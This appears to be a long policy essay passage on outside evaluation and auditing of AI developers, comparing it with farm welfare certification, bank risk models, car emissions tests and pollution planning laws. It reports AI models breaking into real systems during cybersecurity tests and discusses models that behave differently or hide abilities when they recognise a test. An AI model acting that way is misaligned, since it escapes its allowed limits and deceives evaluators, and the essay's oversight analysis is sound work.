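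METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which came out of this investigation, agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low. It also said those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further after reading the results and wrote that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" seemed to have been crossed.

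Hardly anyone else can judge whether she is right, because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions, but said that the withheld data were proprietary and could have helped competitors speed up their research. That worry is sensible, and publishing ways to speed up AI development could itself be dangerous. But the redactions leave the public unable to check the view of the best-informed outsiders, who think the company may have passed one of its own thresholds. A regulator with the right to see the full evidence could resolve this without publishing anything.

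### Access on the company's terms

Preparing records for outside reviewers can expose problems before the review begins. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In August, staff preparing transcripts for METR found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says the company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity.

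Companies still choose which outsiders get access and on what terms. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes the three levels of access that Anthropic announced in October 2026, after further talks. OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators in November. One of them, Apollo Research, has published its terms, which Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

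| Arrangement | What the evaluator can see | The company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, lowest level (SecureBio) | Material for a narrow investigation | The company must approve publication |
| Anthropic, middle level | More information | No approval needed; the company can redact, and the evaluator can publicly challenge the redactions |
| Anthropic, highest level (METR) | Roughly what an employee on the risk assessment team sees | Similar to the middle level |
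| OpenAI pilot (Apollo Research) | Selected models, training data, evaluation results, monitoring systems and researchers | The company can ask for confidential material to be redacted, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

Even METR's six people at Anthropic can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Apollo can't publish anything based on conversations with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. The restriction protects OpenAI from rumours, but it could also suppress remarks that might start an investigation, such as an engineer's complaint that managers cut a test short. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but thinks the arrangement falls short of Sam Altman's promise in September to give them the same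 access as employees.

### Whether the evaluators are independent enough

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, isn't meaningfully independent, and has no authority over Anthropic that the company can't take away. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have to step aside. METR also came up with the idea of company scaling policies, the type of document it now reviews.

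Despite these ties, METR has criticized Anthropic in its published reviews, calling one argument inadequate in May and another far from adequate in October. Ties could still affect which questions reviewers think of asking, and nobody outside would notice. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because Anthropic can release a model despite a damning review and choose a different reviewer next time. Mother Jones contrasts this with bank examiners, whose standards of independence are far more rigorous.

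The shortage of staff looks easier to fix. Four researchers spent a combined 44 working weeks on METR's investigation of research speed. If each of twelve developers needed four investigations of that size every year, the work would take 2,112 weeks, or about 46 people full-time. Recruiting them would be harder than paying them, as with government reviewers of company plans, especially if they mustn't want a job at the company they are investigating or be friends with its staff.

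### Proposals for proper audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a profession of private auditors with secure access to confidential information. They would check a company's claims and judge its practices against regulations and industry best practice. This goes beyond the Illinois audits, which mostly concern compliance, and would give auditors grounds to criticise a company's plan even if the company had followed it perfectly.

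The audits would cover whole companies as well as individual models, because a model can do harm inside a company even if it is never released. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) similarly argues that regular assessments of a whole company are more promising than checks on each model at release. METR had already tried this approach in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Companies are easier to compare when they are studied over the same month than when each is reviewed separately on privately negotiated terms.

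Brundage and colleagues would also give each conclusion an expiry condition, since a change to a model can make an audit misleading within days. To protect independence, they want auditors to disclose financial relationships, wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs, and work under standard terms so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor. A separate body with government-approved standards would oversee the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. They also call for urgent research into ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. The contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would probably get some of the work. That is a conflict of interest, though a competent proposal would be hard to write without them.

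The proposal grades audits by how much confidence they justify. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues put the best current practice at level 1, where auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. They recommended that the leading developers aim for level 2 in the near term, which would give auditors more confidential access, rely less on the company's statements and cover more of the company. METR's autumn investigation at Anthropic seems closer to level 2, at least on the one subject it covered. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at level 4, and Brundage and colleagues say that levels 3 and 4 aren't yet technically or organisationally feasible. For now, an auditor can catch carelessness or overconfidence but might miss deliberate deception.

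## Farm animal welfare certification as a comparison

Karnofsky used farm animal welfare as his example of a really prescriptive standard. Private certifiers write detailed rules for farms and send auditors to check that farms follow them. The RSPCA, a British animal welfare charity, started its scheme in 1994 and now certifies about 4,000 members under the name RSPCA Assured. Certifiers therefore have decades of experience with writing rules that an inspector can check and finding out what inspectors miss, two problems that AI auditors are only beginning to face.

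### From the hen house to the label

Certified Humane is an American label run by a charity, Humane Farm Animal Care. Its *Standards for Production of Egg Laying Hens* (2023) prohibit all cages and give figures for most of what a hen needs. A farmer planning a single-level house with litter throughout for 10,000 hens can work out the requirements before building it.

| Item | Requirement | Amount for 10,000 hens |
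|---|---|---|
| Floor space | 1.5 square feet per hen | 15,000 square feet |
| Perches | 6 inches per hen, at least 20% of it raised | 5,000 feet, including 1,000 feet raised |
| Nests | One box per 5 hens, or 9 square feet of shared nest per 100 | 2,000 boxes, or 900 square feet |
| Nipple drinkers | One per 12 hens | 834 |
| Ammonia in the air | No more than 25 parts per million, except briefly in severe weather | The same |

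The minimum space falls to 1.2 square feet in a house with a raised slatted area, and to 1 square foot in a multi-tier house with enough overhead perches. The hens don't have to go outdoors.

Humane Farm Animal Care's *Program/Policy Manual* (2019) explains how a farm gets the charity's label. The farmer fills in a questionnaire, and the charity's staff check whether the farm seems able to comply. An inspector then visits, interviews managers and workers, reads the farm's records, watches how staff care for the animals, and completes a checklist covering every standard. The inspector reports to the charity, whose staff decide whether the farm can use the label. A farm with a minor failure, such as a single lapse in a procedure, can use the label for 30 days while it corrects the problem. A major failure, such as refusing to let the inspector see a record, means the farm doesn't get the label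 or loses it. Certificates last a year, and then the farm needs another inspection.

In 2019 a farm paid $75 to apply, $700 a day for each inspector, and 7 cents for every case of 360 eggs it sold under the label. If each hen lays 300 eggs a year, a farm with 10,000 hens would pay about $580 in label fees and about $1,360 in total, assuming one inspector visits for one day. A company with 10 million hens would pay about $580,000 in label fees, and the charity would lose that income if it withdrew the certificate. Donations make the charity less dependent on such customers, but it still has a conflict of interest. Illinois has ruled out this kind of payment for AI auditors.

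The charity can also make "unannounced" inspections, but the inspector may contact the farm up to 24 hours ahead. According to the manual, this is because the staff an inspector needs to see may otherwise be away.

### Rival labels and the pull of the first draft

Karnofsky wrote a short case study of these schemes for people designing AI standards. He based it on a conversation with Lewis Bollard, who led Open Philanthropy's work on farm animal welfare. One expert's account is limited evidence, but the certifiers' documents support much of it.

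Karnofsky found many competing standards. Some mostly describe what the industry already does, and nearly every company adopts them. Independent animal welfare groups run others, which require more and attract fewer farms. In the American egg industry, for example, the trade association United Egg Producers launched its certification programme in 2002 with guidelines for hens in conventional cages, and it still publishes guidelines for caged hens (*2025 UEP Cage Guidelines*, 2024). By contrast, the charity ASPCA (2019) recommends Certified Humane and two other labels, all of which require farms to be cage-free.

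The labels also differ in the share of their standards that a farm must meet. The three programmes that the ASPCA recommends say they require 100%. American Humane Society's *Broiler Chicken Audit Tool* (2025) sets a pass mark of 85% for farms that raise chickens for meat, but they must also pass every mandatory item and submit a plan to correct any remaining failures. The difference is smaller than these figures suggest, because Certified Humane, one of the three, also gives farms time to correct minor failures. Shoppers comparing two "humane" labels are unlikely to know these rules.

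Bollard's most useful observation for AI is that certifiers revising a standard usually want to keep about as many participants as they have, so they don't change the requirements much. The first version can therefore matter for decades. United Egg Producers' *Cage-Free Housing Animal Welfare Guidelines for U.S. Egg Laying Flocks* (2023) added or improved other rules but kept the 2017 floor space requirement. The RSPCA says it fully reviews its standards about every two years. But according to RSPCA Assured's *New standards Q&A* (2025), its 2017 standards for laying hens stayed in use until July 2025 because it paused their replacement while it dealt with the industry's concerns, especially about natural daylight.

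Other certifiers and regulators can also build on the first draft of a voluntary standard, which can end up binding farmers who never chose to follow it. Humane Farm Animal Care based its hen standards on the RSPCA's. Washington State Legislature's *Commercial egg layer operations* requires some farms to provide at least the floor space in United Egg Producers' 2017 guidelines, which it cites by name. The California Department of Food and Agriculture used private certifiers' manuals to support its inspection rules. The US Department of Agriculture's *QAD 709 Procedure* (2025) goes further, requiring private certification before eggs in packages with the department's grade mark can be labeled "pasture raised".

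Karnofsky didn't think a weak first draft was final, since anyone dissatisfied with it can start a stricter rival. But rivalry can also weaken standards, and Fair Trade coffee is a well-known example. The American certifier Fair Trade USA left the international Fairtrade organisation at the end of 2011 and began certifying coffee from large estates as well as small farmers' cooperatives. It said it wanted to reach more workers, while critics saw a weaker standard under almost the same name. This supports the worry that flexible schemes drift downward, but it is only one case, and the RSPCA made its own standard stricter when it added a daylight requirement, though it did so late.

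Bollard also credited activists with much of the previous decade's progress, including those who protested outside companies and took no part in writing standards. Compassion in World Farming's *Business case for a cage-free transition* (2024) counts more than 2,500 corporate commitments to cage-free eggs worldwide. The organization has given companies over 790 awards for cage-free policies or commitments, which it says are set to benefit 112 million hens a year. These figures cover promises and expected benefits, so they don't measure how many hens have left their cages.

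A company that has promised to follow a standard has some reason to comply even if nobody audits it. A whistleblower or undercover investigator may expose violations, and a false claim could amount to fraud against customers or investors. As with AI test plans, vague promises are safer for the company, because "we care about our hens" is much harder to prove false than "no cages".

Bollard advised people who write standards to hold "listening meetings" with companies early, so that they feel included and can raise their concerns in time. This probably helps persuade companies to join. But if the first draft has a lasting influence on the standard, early meetings also give companies a say when it matters most.

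### What a hen is given and how she fares

Farm animal welfare also has a dispute over what a standard should measure. Input measures record what the farmer provides, such as space, perches and litter, while outcome measures record the animals' condition, such as how many are lame, injured or dead.

Inputs are easier to specify and check. An inspector can settle a disagreement about floor space with a tape measure, and a farmer knows what to build. But a checklist of space, nests and perches would pass two flocks in identical houses even if a skilled manager stopped feather pecking early in one and nobody noticed it in the other until the hens had started killing each other.

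Outcome-based standards are closer to what people care about, and they leave farmers free to find their own solutions. But outcomes take more skill to measure, and they vary with the animals' age and breed. Farmers can't be sure of passing when they build the animals' housing, and bad outcomes appear in the records only after the animals have suffered.

In practice, most schemes combine the two. Certified Humane prescribes what it can specify for every farm and asks the farmer to write the rest. It sets all the standards for space, nests and perches itself, but for disease and injury each farm has to write an animal health plan with a vet, including its own "tolerance limits" for the flock's performance. If a flock goes outside those limits, the farm must develop a programme of action. The health plan is much like an AI developer's safety framework, because the company writes it and it contains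 thresholds, but it is part of the kind of standard that Karnofsky offered as a contrast.

Outcome measures have gained support. The European Commission reports that the EU's animal welfare strategy for 2012 to 2015 promoted an outcome-based approach and wider use of indicators for meat chickens. More recently, the American Humane Society included outcome-based assessments in its first standards for pullets, young hens that haven't started laying.

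### How European farms earn denser barns

The European Union's *Council Directive 2007/43/EC* (2007) combines both approaches in law. It limits how many kilograms of live chicken a farm may keep per square metre of floor, but member states may allow higher limits for farms that meet further conditions. The table applies these limits to a 1,500-square-metre house, assuming each bird weighs 2.5 kg at its heaviest.

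| Limit per square metre | What the farm has to do | Birds in the house |
|---|---|---|
| 33 kg | Follow basic rules, such as dry litter, periods of darkness and two inspections a day | 19,800 |
| 39 kg | Also notify the authorities, document the house and its equipment, and keep heat, humidity and gases within limits | 23,400 |
| 42 kg | Also have a clean record in official monitoring over two years, use guides to good practice, and show low mortality in at least seven consecutive flocks | 25,200 |

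The intermediate level relies on inputs and documents. For example, ammonia can't exceed 20 parts per million at the height of the birds' heads, and when it is above 30°C outside, the house can't be more than 3°C hotter. The top level adds an outcome. According to the annexes, which the Council of the European Union adopted with the directive, a flock's mortality must be below

1% + 0.06% × age at slaughter in days.

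The limit is 3.52% (1% + 2.52%) for a flock slaughtered at 42 days and 3.10% for one slaughtered at 35 days. The allowance for age makes sense because more birds die the longer a flock is kept.

The farmer calculates the percentage by dividing each day's deaths by the number of birds present that day, then adding up the daily rates. The total is slightly higher than the share of the original flock that dies. If deaths are spread evenly over 42 days, a total of 3.52% means about 3.46% of the original birds have died, or roughly 810 out of 23,400. Seven such flocks, with a week for cleaning between them, would take about eleven months.

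The farmer keeps the mortality records, but an outsider can check them. At the slaughterhouse, staff supervised by an official vet compare the reported deaths with the number of birds that arrive. A farmer who hides 500 deaths will deliver 500 fewer birds than the records imply. The vet also looks for skin inflammation, parasites and other signs of poor conditions on the farm. If the findings suggest poor welfare, the vet must inform the farmer and the authorities.

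Mortality is still a crude measure of welfare. A lame chicken counts as a death if the farmer kills it to end its suffering, but not if it survives until slaughter. A farmer close to the mortality limit therefore has a reason to leave it alive, even though the basic rules require farmers to treat or kill suffering birds immediately. Authorities can waive the limit if the farmer shows that the deaths were exceptional or had causes beyond the farmer's control.

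The directive's initial stocking limits were also lenient. Czirjak and Gavra, in *European Union recomandation for stocking density to broiler*, report that the EU's scientific committee thought farms could avoid major welfare problems only at 25 kg per square metre or less. Even the directive's lowest limit is about a third higher. That limit is close to the 34 kg that the British government was already recommending in 2005, which fits Bollard's point about standards that begin near current practice. The same committee had found welfare unsatisfactory in fast-growing breeds, but the directive didn't restrict those breeds and only asked for a report on genetics.

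Farms that keep more of their birds alive are allowed to crowd them further. This may be reasonable if good ventilation and management offset the effects of crowding, and the directive's preamble cites evidence that a good indoor climate reduces those effects. But the extra crowding can cancel some of the benefit that good management brings to the birds.

### What auditors and cameras find

In June 2024 the campaign group Animal Rising published footage from about 40 farms in the RSPCA's scheme. Plant Based News' *Chris Packham Calls On RSPCA To Suspend 'Assured' Welfare Label* reports that the group alleged 280 breaches of legal standards and found suffering on every farm. The BBC's *RSPCA launches review of its farm animal welfare scheme* reports that sixty organisations wanted the scheme scrapped.

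The charity investigated the farms itself and commissioned the accountancy firm Crowe to review a random sample of others. The two sets of results are fairly similar.

| | Farms that campaigners filmed | Crowe's random sample |
|---|---|---|
| Farms assessed | 40 | 200 |
| Farms with no failures | 18 (45%) | 50% |
| Total failures | 90 | 294 |
| Average per farm | 2.25 | 1.47 |

A farm has to meet more than 500 standards on average, so these are low numbers. Crowe's *RSPCA Assured*, from October 2024, concluded that the scheme was operating effectively. It also found that unannounced visits turned up about as many failures as the usual planned ones, which is some evidence that farms don't prepare heavily for inspections.

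The review has several weaknesses, though. The scheme's own assessors carried out about half of the visits without an independent auditor present, and the visits didn't cover all the standards. The scheme also didn't grade failures by severity, so a missing straw bale and a neglected animal could each count as one failure. The RSPCA calls Crowe's review evidence that the scheme makes a real difference to animals' lives, but Crowe measured compliance with the standards. To find out whether certification improves welfare, somebody would have to compare certified farms with similar uncertified ones, preferably by examining the animals.

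The results for the filmed farms are also less reassuring than the averages suggest. The RSPCA said it couldn't find evidence for most of the allegations, but it expelled three of the 40 farms and sanctioned nine others. Almost a third of the farms had therefore done something serious enough for the RSPCA to act, which it did only after campaigners published their footage.

Later cases suggest that ordinary inspections miss mistreatment. In November 2025 campaigners filmed Two Pools Farm, a dairy near Bristol that was in the RSPCA's scheme and supplied the retailer M&S. According to Plant Based News' *Workers 'Hit, Drag, And Swear' At Cows On Award-Winning UK Dairy Farm*, workers hurriedly removed a dead calf before an M&S inspector arrived. The inspector stayed ten minutes and didn't enter any pens. Less than a minute after the inspector left, the cameras recorded a worker repeatedly hitting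 a calf in the face.

That was a retailer's inspection, not the RSPCA's, and the campaigners didn't help the certifier act quickly. In MK.ru's *Над коровами издевались на ферме «золотого стандарта»* (2026), a Russian report on the case, the farm's owner says the footage is nearly a year old and the people involved have left. The RSPCA said it would have suspended the farm immediately if it had known at the time. The farm had left the scheme in December 2025.

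In California, activists used a drone to film workers kicking and punching calves at a ranch that the American Humane Society had certified. The Los Angeles Times article *Footage shows Central Valley dairy workers kicking young calves* (2026) reports that the ranch dismissed a worker, and that the certifier and a milk brand supplied by a related dairy concluded that the problem was isolated. Both had an interest in that conclusion. It may still be right, but their audit took place after everyone at the ranch knew about the footage.

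Undercover filming is a very good way to find out whether audits can miss serious abuse, but it can't show how common abuse is, since campaigners choose the farms and which clips to publish. FarmingUK's *Arla and Tesco suspend dairy farms after shocking welfare allegations* (2026) reports that the British assurance scheme Red Tractor objected to edited footage and asked when and where the incidents happened. But the dairy cooperative Arla confirmed unacceptable behaviour and stopped collecting milk from several of the farms in that investigation.

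### "Humane washing"

Critics say that welfare labels make farming look much kinder than it is, which they call humane washing or welfare washing. They object partly to the labels' wording. In The Independent's *'Outdoor-bred' RSPCA Assured pigs found 'suffering and lame' in farm barns*, the broadcaster Iolo Williams says that "outdoor-bred" pigs spend around 80% of their lives indoors. A farm can follow every rule behind such a label and still mislead shoppers.

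Another concern, raised in Ethical Globe's *Why schemes like RSPCA Assured are welfare washing*, is that membership and licence fees give the label and the industry a shared interest. The more basic objection is that certification makes people comfortable with practices they might otherwise reject. Jane Tredgett, a former vice chair of the RSPCA, asks why a charity that says it opposes factory farming certifies what she regards as factory farms.

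The RSPCA replies that the animals would be worse off without the scheme. Britain farms more than a billion animals a year, and the charity says the state carries out welfare investigations on only 3% of farms. It also says that turkeys, dairy cattle, salmon and several other animals have no specific legal protection. Its standards prohibit cages and the fastest-growing chickens, and it still campaigns for stronger laws. It has promised more unannounced visits and is considering body cameras and more CCTV. The Grocer reports that visits will rise from one a year to as many as four.

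Both sides could be right, because a scheme can improve conditions on the farms that join and still make the public less interested in changing the law. The second effect is much harder to measure, and neither Crowe's visits nor the campaigners' cameras provide evidence about it. AI safety frameworks carry the same risk, because a published plan may reassure legislators whether or not its tests are good.

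### How far the comparison holds

The most important difference is that a cage is easy to see. An inspector can measure a hen house in an afternoon and expect the same result the next day, but an evaluator may miss a model's dangerous ability without enough elicitation. Karnofsky made a similar point when he asked for more case studies, saying that farm standards seemed easy to verify and that AI standards might not be.

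He also noted that most standards are checklists, whereas an AI standard might need to require stronger safeguards when there are stronger signs of danger. Some farming rules already work this way. The European limit on crowding, for example, depends on a farm's mortality record. But giving AI developers more freedom on the same basis would be risky. Seven flocks of 23,400 chickens provide data on more than 160,000 birds, some of which die in every flock, while seven AI releases without a catastrophe provide only seven observations of something that everyone expects to be rare. The absence of disasters would therefore be little reason to trust a developer, though a good one could earn trust through its conduct in audits.

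Farm certification is most reliable for fixed features, such as the size of a barn. It is less reliable for how workers treat animals, because a worker who hits calves can stop during an inspection. A model may likewise behave better when it recognises a test. This is another reason for AI rules to prescribe things an inspector can see, such as isolated networks, and not to rely on a short scheduled test for anything that can change under observation. AI developers have one advantage over farms, because they can record nearly everything their models do. But someone has to read the records, as Anthropic learned after its first search missed the January break-in.

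A voluntary label is also much less useful for AI than for farm animal welfare, unless it becomes the basis for law. Animals on farms that meet a high welfare standard benefit even if only a tenth of farms meet it. But if only the careful AI developers join, the public is still exposed to the other developers' models.

The first draft of a standard may also shape later ones in AI law. New York and Illinois adopted the ten framework topics in California's law. A legislature that wants a stricter standard later will have to persuade companies and officials who have organised their work around the existing one. But a strict first draft can still be weakened, as Anthropic showed when it abandoned its commitment to pause. Farm standards are probably more stable because many farms have built animal housing to meet them and no single farm can change them, whereas an AI developer can change its own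 plan.

The problem of competing labels may also arise in AI safety. A developer that can choose among evaluators could pick the most lenient, as a farmer can with certifiers, and the public would find the differences just as hard to follow. The ASPCA helps shoppers by publishing a table of which labels prohibit cages and how much space each requires. Scores for developers' safety frameworks serve a similar purpose. Both compare written commitments rather than actual practice, in the ASPCA's case because certifiers keep individual farms' audit results confidential.

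Activists may have less power over AI companies. Supermarkets care about the reputation of their milk and can buy it elsewhere, so a farm can lose its customers within days of an activist's video. A bank that uses a model to write software has less reason to ask whether the model could help someone make a pathogen. Outsiders can test a model after its release, but they cannot film its training the way activists film farms. If a company uses a model only internally, its employees have to expose any problems, and they are much easier to identify and punish than an activist with a drone.

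## What other industries show

Farm animal welfare is only one possible comparison. *Case studies on social-welfare-based standards in various industries* (Karnofsky, 2024) links to several dozen studies that Karnofsky gathered to inform work on AI standards, including ones on nuclear safety and bank capital. Governments have divided testing between companies and officials in many ways, and some of these arrangements have run long enough to show where they fail.

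| Industry | Who designs the test | Who judges the result |
|---|---|---|
| Bank capital | The bank, with a supervisor's approval | The bank, with checks by the supervisor |
| Car emissions | Governments | An official authority, mainly from laboratory results |
| Toxic chemicals in 14 American states | The plant | The plant |
| Offshore oil in Britain | The operator | A regulator, which must accept the operator's safety case |
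| New drugs in the United States | The drug company, sometimes by agreement with the regulator | The regulator |
| Aircraft in the United States | The manufacturer, under public safety rules | The regulator, partly through the manufacturer's own employees |

### German banks and their risk models

Banks have to fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, so that shareholders bear the first losses when borrowers default. Under an international agreement of 1988, regulators sorted loans into a few broad categories with a fixed capital requirement for each. A bank could choose the riskiest loans in a category, which paid more interest but needed no extra capital. A later agreement, Basel II, took effect in Germany in 2007. It let banks estimate each borrower's chance of default with models they designed, and a formula turned the estimate into a capital requirement.

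The supervision of banks' internal models was much like requiring official approval for a company-written test plan. A bank had to show that it had used a model internally for at least three years, and supervisors examined the model before it could affect the bank's capital. Many banks had more than 100 models, with thousands of parameters.

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) uses an unusually good method to check the banks' estimates. It compares two estimates of the same firm's chance of default in the same year, only one of which affected a bank's capital requirement. This was possible because many firms borrowed from more than one bank, and supervisors approved the new approach for one group of loans at a time. The 45 banks that adopted it, out of 1,603 German banks in the data, therefore had some loans under the new rules and some under the old for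 several years. They estimated the chance of default for both, but a low estimate reduced the capital requirement only under the new rules.

Banks' estimates of the chance of default were 22% to 29% lower when they affected capital requirements. A bank that lends €10 million without security and reports the median estimate, 0.38%, needs €519,000 of capital. If that estimate is 22% too low, the true chance is about 0.49% and the bank should have €585,000.

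The gap was wider when Behn and colleagues compared the estimates with actual defaults. They divided about 238,000 loans under the new rules into four equal groups by reported risk.

| Reported risk | Actual default rate, as a multiple of the reported one | Capital per €100 lent, using reported risk | Capital per €100 lent, using actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | About 9 | €1.90 | €6.10 |
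| Second quarter | 4.5 | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| Third quarter | 2.7 | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Highest quarter | 1.2 | €13.50 | €14.30 |

In total, the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital for these loans, or 76% more than they had to hold.

Part of this has an innocent explanation. The bank with the most optimistic view of a firm is likely to offer it the best terms and win its business, so the risk estimates on actual loans will tend to be too low even if every bank is honest. But the banks charged higher interest on the loans they reported as safer, even when lending to the same firm in the same year, which suggests they knew about the risk. The errors were also largest where a low estimate saved the most capital, and among banks that were short of capital. Behn and colleagues think the banks used the discretion the rules gave them, and don't accuse them of fraud.

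Supervisors had hundreds of models to check and looked at them one at a time, often with too little data to tell a biased model from bad luck. They also couldn't see the interest rates. The problem was concentrated in new loans, rather than in sudden cuts to the estimates for existing borrowers, which supervisors would probably have noticed. A model could have a good record when supervisors approved it and become less accurate once the bank's capital depended on it.

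An approved AI test plan could deteriorate in the same way. A regulator could look for an equivalent of the interest rate, a figure the company has no reason to understate. For example, if a developer advertises a model's excellent results in biological research but reports low scores on dangerous biology tests, the regulator should ask why.

Behn and colleagues expect that models written by supervisors would be less biased, but doubt this would solve the problem, because banks would adjust their lending to suit whatever formula the supervisors chose. They prefer simpler rules that leave banks less discretion. They don't calculate whether the reform did more harm than good. Banks that adopted it increased their lending by about 9% compared with other banks, which may have benefited borrowers.

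European supervisors kept the models and checked them much more closely. *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021), from the European Central Bank (ECB), describes 200 on-site investigations at 65 large banks, which produced more than 5,800 findings, about 30% of them severe. The ECB estimated that the resulting restrictions and corrections would raise the banks' risk-weighted assets, on which their capital requirements are based, by 12%, or about €275 billion. At a basic requirement of 8%, that means €22 billion more capital. The ECB still concluded that banks could keep using their own models, and it attributed some of the findings to rules that had been unclear.

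The review also shows how a reviewer's powers depend on the rules. The ECB was more likely to tell a bank to change what it was doing when the rules prescribed a method. It often told banks that could design their own approach to document, analyse and justify it better. A reviewer of AI test plans might similarly get longer explanations from developers when it needs better tests.

Newer international rules, Basel III, add something like a public minimum by limiting how low a bank's estimates can go and how far its models can reduce its total capital requirement. American regulators want to go further. In March 2026 they proposed to stop using banks' own models for credit risk, according to the FDIC, the agency that insures bank deposits. The OCC (2026), another bank regulator, says the proposal would keep models for market risk, which comes from changing prices, with a standard method as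 a fallback. Schroeder (2026) reported in *Fed set to finalize 'Basel' bank capital rules by end of year* that the Federal Reserve's head of supervision told Congress on 1 December she expected a final vote that month.

### A car test that everyone knew in advance

Europe's limits on carbon dioxide from cars relied on a prescriptive standard. Every new model took the same laboratory test, and carmakers knew what the test involved before they designed the car.

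*On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values?* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026), a study from the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, compares cars' official CO2 emissions with their emissions on the road. New cars in 2001 emitted about 4% more on the road than in the official test. By 2016 the gap was about 37%. Carmakers could widen it without breaking the law, because the test was undemanding and gave them some freedom in how they prepared the car.

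The EU began to introduce a more realistic test in 2017. Díaz and colleagues used data from fuel meters in about 8 million cars and found a gap of 18% for cars registered in 2021 and 19% for those registered in 2023. The gap was smaller, at 11% to 12%, in data reported by German drivers. Both estimates are well below 37%, so a government can fix a bad test. But the EU had used the old test since it adopted its emission limits in 2009, and the gap under the new one is growing again.

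Official figures have been much less accurate for plug-in hybrids because they assumed people would drive on battery power far more than they did. These cars emitted about 3.7 times the official amount in 2021 and about five times in 2023. Partly as a result, official figures overstate progress. Excluding zero-emission vehicles, average official emissions fell by 16% between 2018 and 2023, while estimated emissions on the road fell by 1%.

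electrive's *ICCT study finds high CO₂ emissions from modern plug-in hybrids* (2026) reports that the EU plans another correction in 2027, but that a draft in the European Parliament would suspend later ones. So having a public body write the test doesn't guarantee that it will stay strict. A regulator can know that a test is wrong, and know roughly by how much, and still face opposition to changing it.

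The European Commission says that national authorities must now also check official figures by testing cars already in use. American officials had done this for many years. In CleanTechnica's *ICCT* (2017), Uwe Tietge of the ICCT links this testing to a much smaller increase in the gap in the United States. The comparison is only suggestive because the two markets differ in other ways, but it makes sense that carmakers gain less from preparing for a laboratory test if somebody will also test the car on the road.

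Volkswagen broke the law by cheating on emissions tests. *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, from California's air pollution agency, CARB, explains that software in the company's diesel cars detected an official test and turned the pollution controls fully on. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Regulators began to investigate after researchers at West Virginia University, working with the International Council on Clean Transportation, raised questions about the cars' emissions. Volkswagen, which had been selling the cars since 2008, admitted in September 2015 what it had done.

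Volkswagen sold about 590,000 of these cars in the United States, according to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) page *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. The company agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion, or about $4,700 per car. A week after making the case public, the EPA announced that it would start screening cars for such software.

A model that hides its abilities when it recognises a test would make test results misleading, as Volkswagen's software did. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software, so some people knew about it and could have reported it. But an AI model might learn to recognise tests without anyone at the company intending it or knowing. Whistleblower protection wouldn't help in that case, and the regulator would need something closer to a road test. For instance, evaluators could use the model through ordinary customer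 accounts without telling the developer which accounts were theirs.

The European test did have one great advantage over company-written tests. Every car's official figure came from the same procedure, so outsiders could calculate the gap for each manufacturer and track it for more than twenty years. If carmakers had chosen their own tests, researchers would have found it much harder to show that the results were getting less accurate.

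### Pollution plans in fourteen states

Some laws go further than Basel II by letting companies choose their goals as well as their methods. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) studied laws that required American manufacturing plants to review how they used toxic chemicals and write plans to reduce the risk. The plants usually didn't have to carry out the plans, so these laws were even weaker than California's SB 53.

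Fourteen states adopted such laws, so Bennear could compare changes at their plants with changes elsewhere. Her data covered about 31,000 plants. Those that had to write plans reduced their toxic releases more than the others did, by roughly 30%, and were more likely to change their production methods to use or waste less of the chemicals. Another study, *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, found strong evidence that pollution prevention programmes can affect releases.

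This is probably the best evidence that making companies plan can change what they do, because it comes from thousands of plants and includes a comparison group. Most other evidence comes from a few famous disasters. But the plants reported their own releases, so some of the improvement might be in the reporting. According to a related paper on pollution prevention plans, closer monitoring could raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can verify the reports. The states that passed these laws may also have differed from the others in ways that are hard to measure.

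Plant managers had a financial motive that AI developers mostly lack. Chemicals cost money to buy and dispose of, so a manager who has to study the plant's waste may find changes that pay for themselves. An AI developer that writes a test plan may also find some cheap improvements, such as better records or clearer responsibilities, but delaying a profitable model is less likely to save it money. Bennear's result therefore supports requiring plans, but provides little evidence about whether a plan would restrain a company when safety is expensive.

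### Safety cases in the North Sea

On 6 July 1988, gas leaked and exploded on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the British part of the North Sea, and 167 people died. Workers had removed a safety valve from a pump for maintenance, and the night shift started the pump without knowing the valve was missing. A government inspector had visited the platform the month before. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, found the inspection far too superficial to reveal how badly the operator managed safety.

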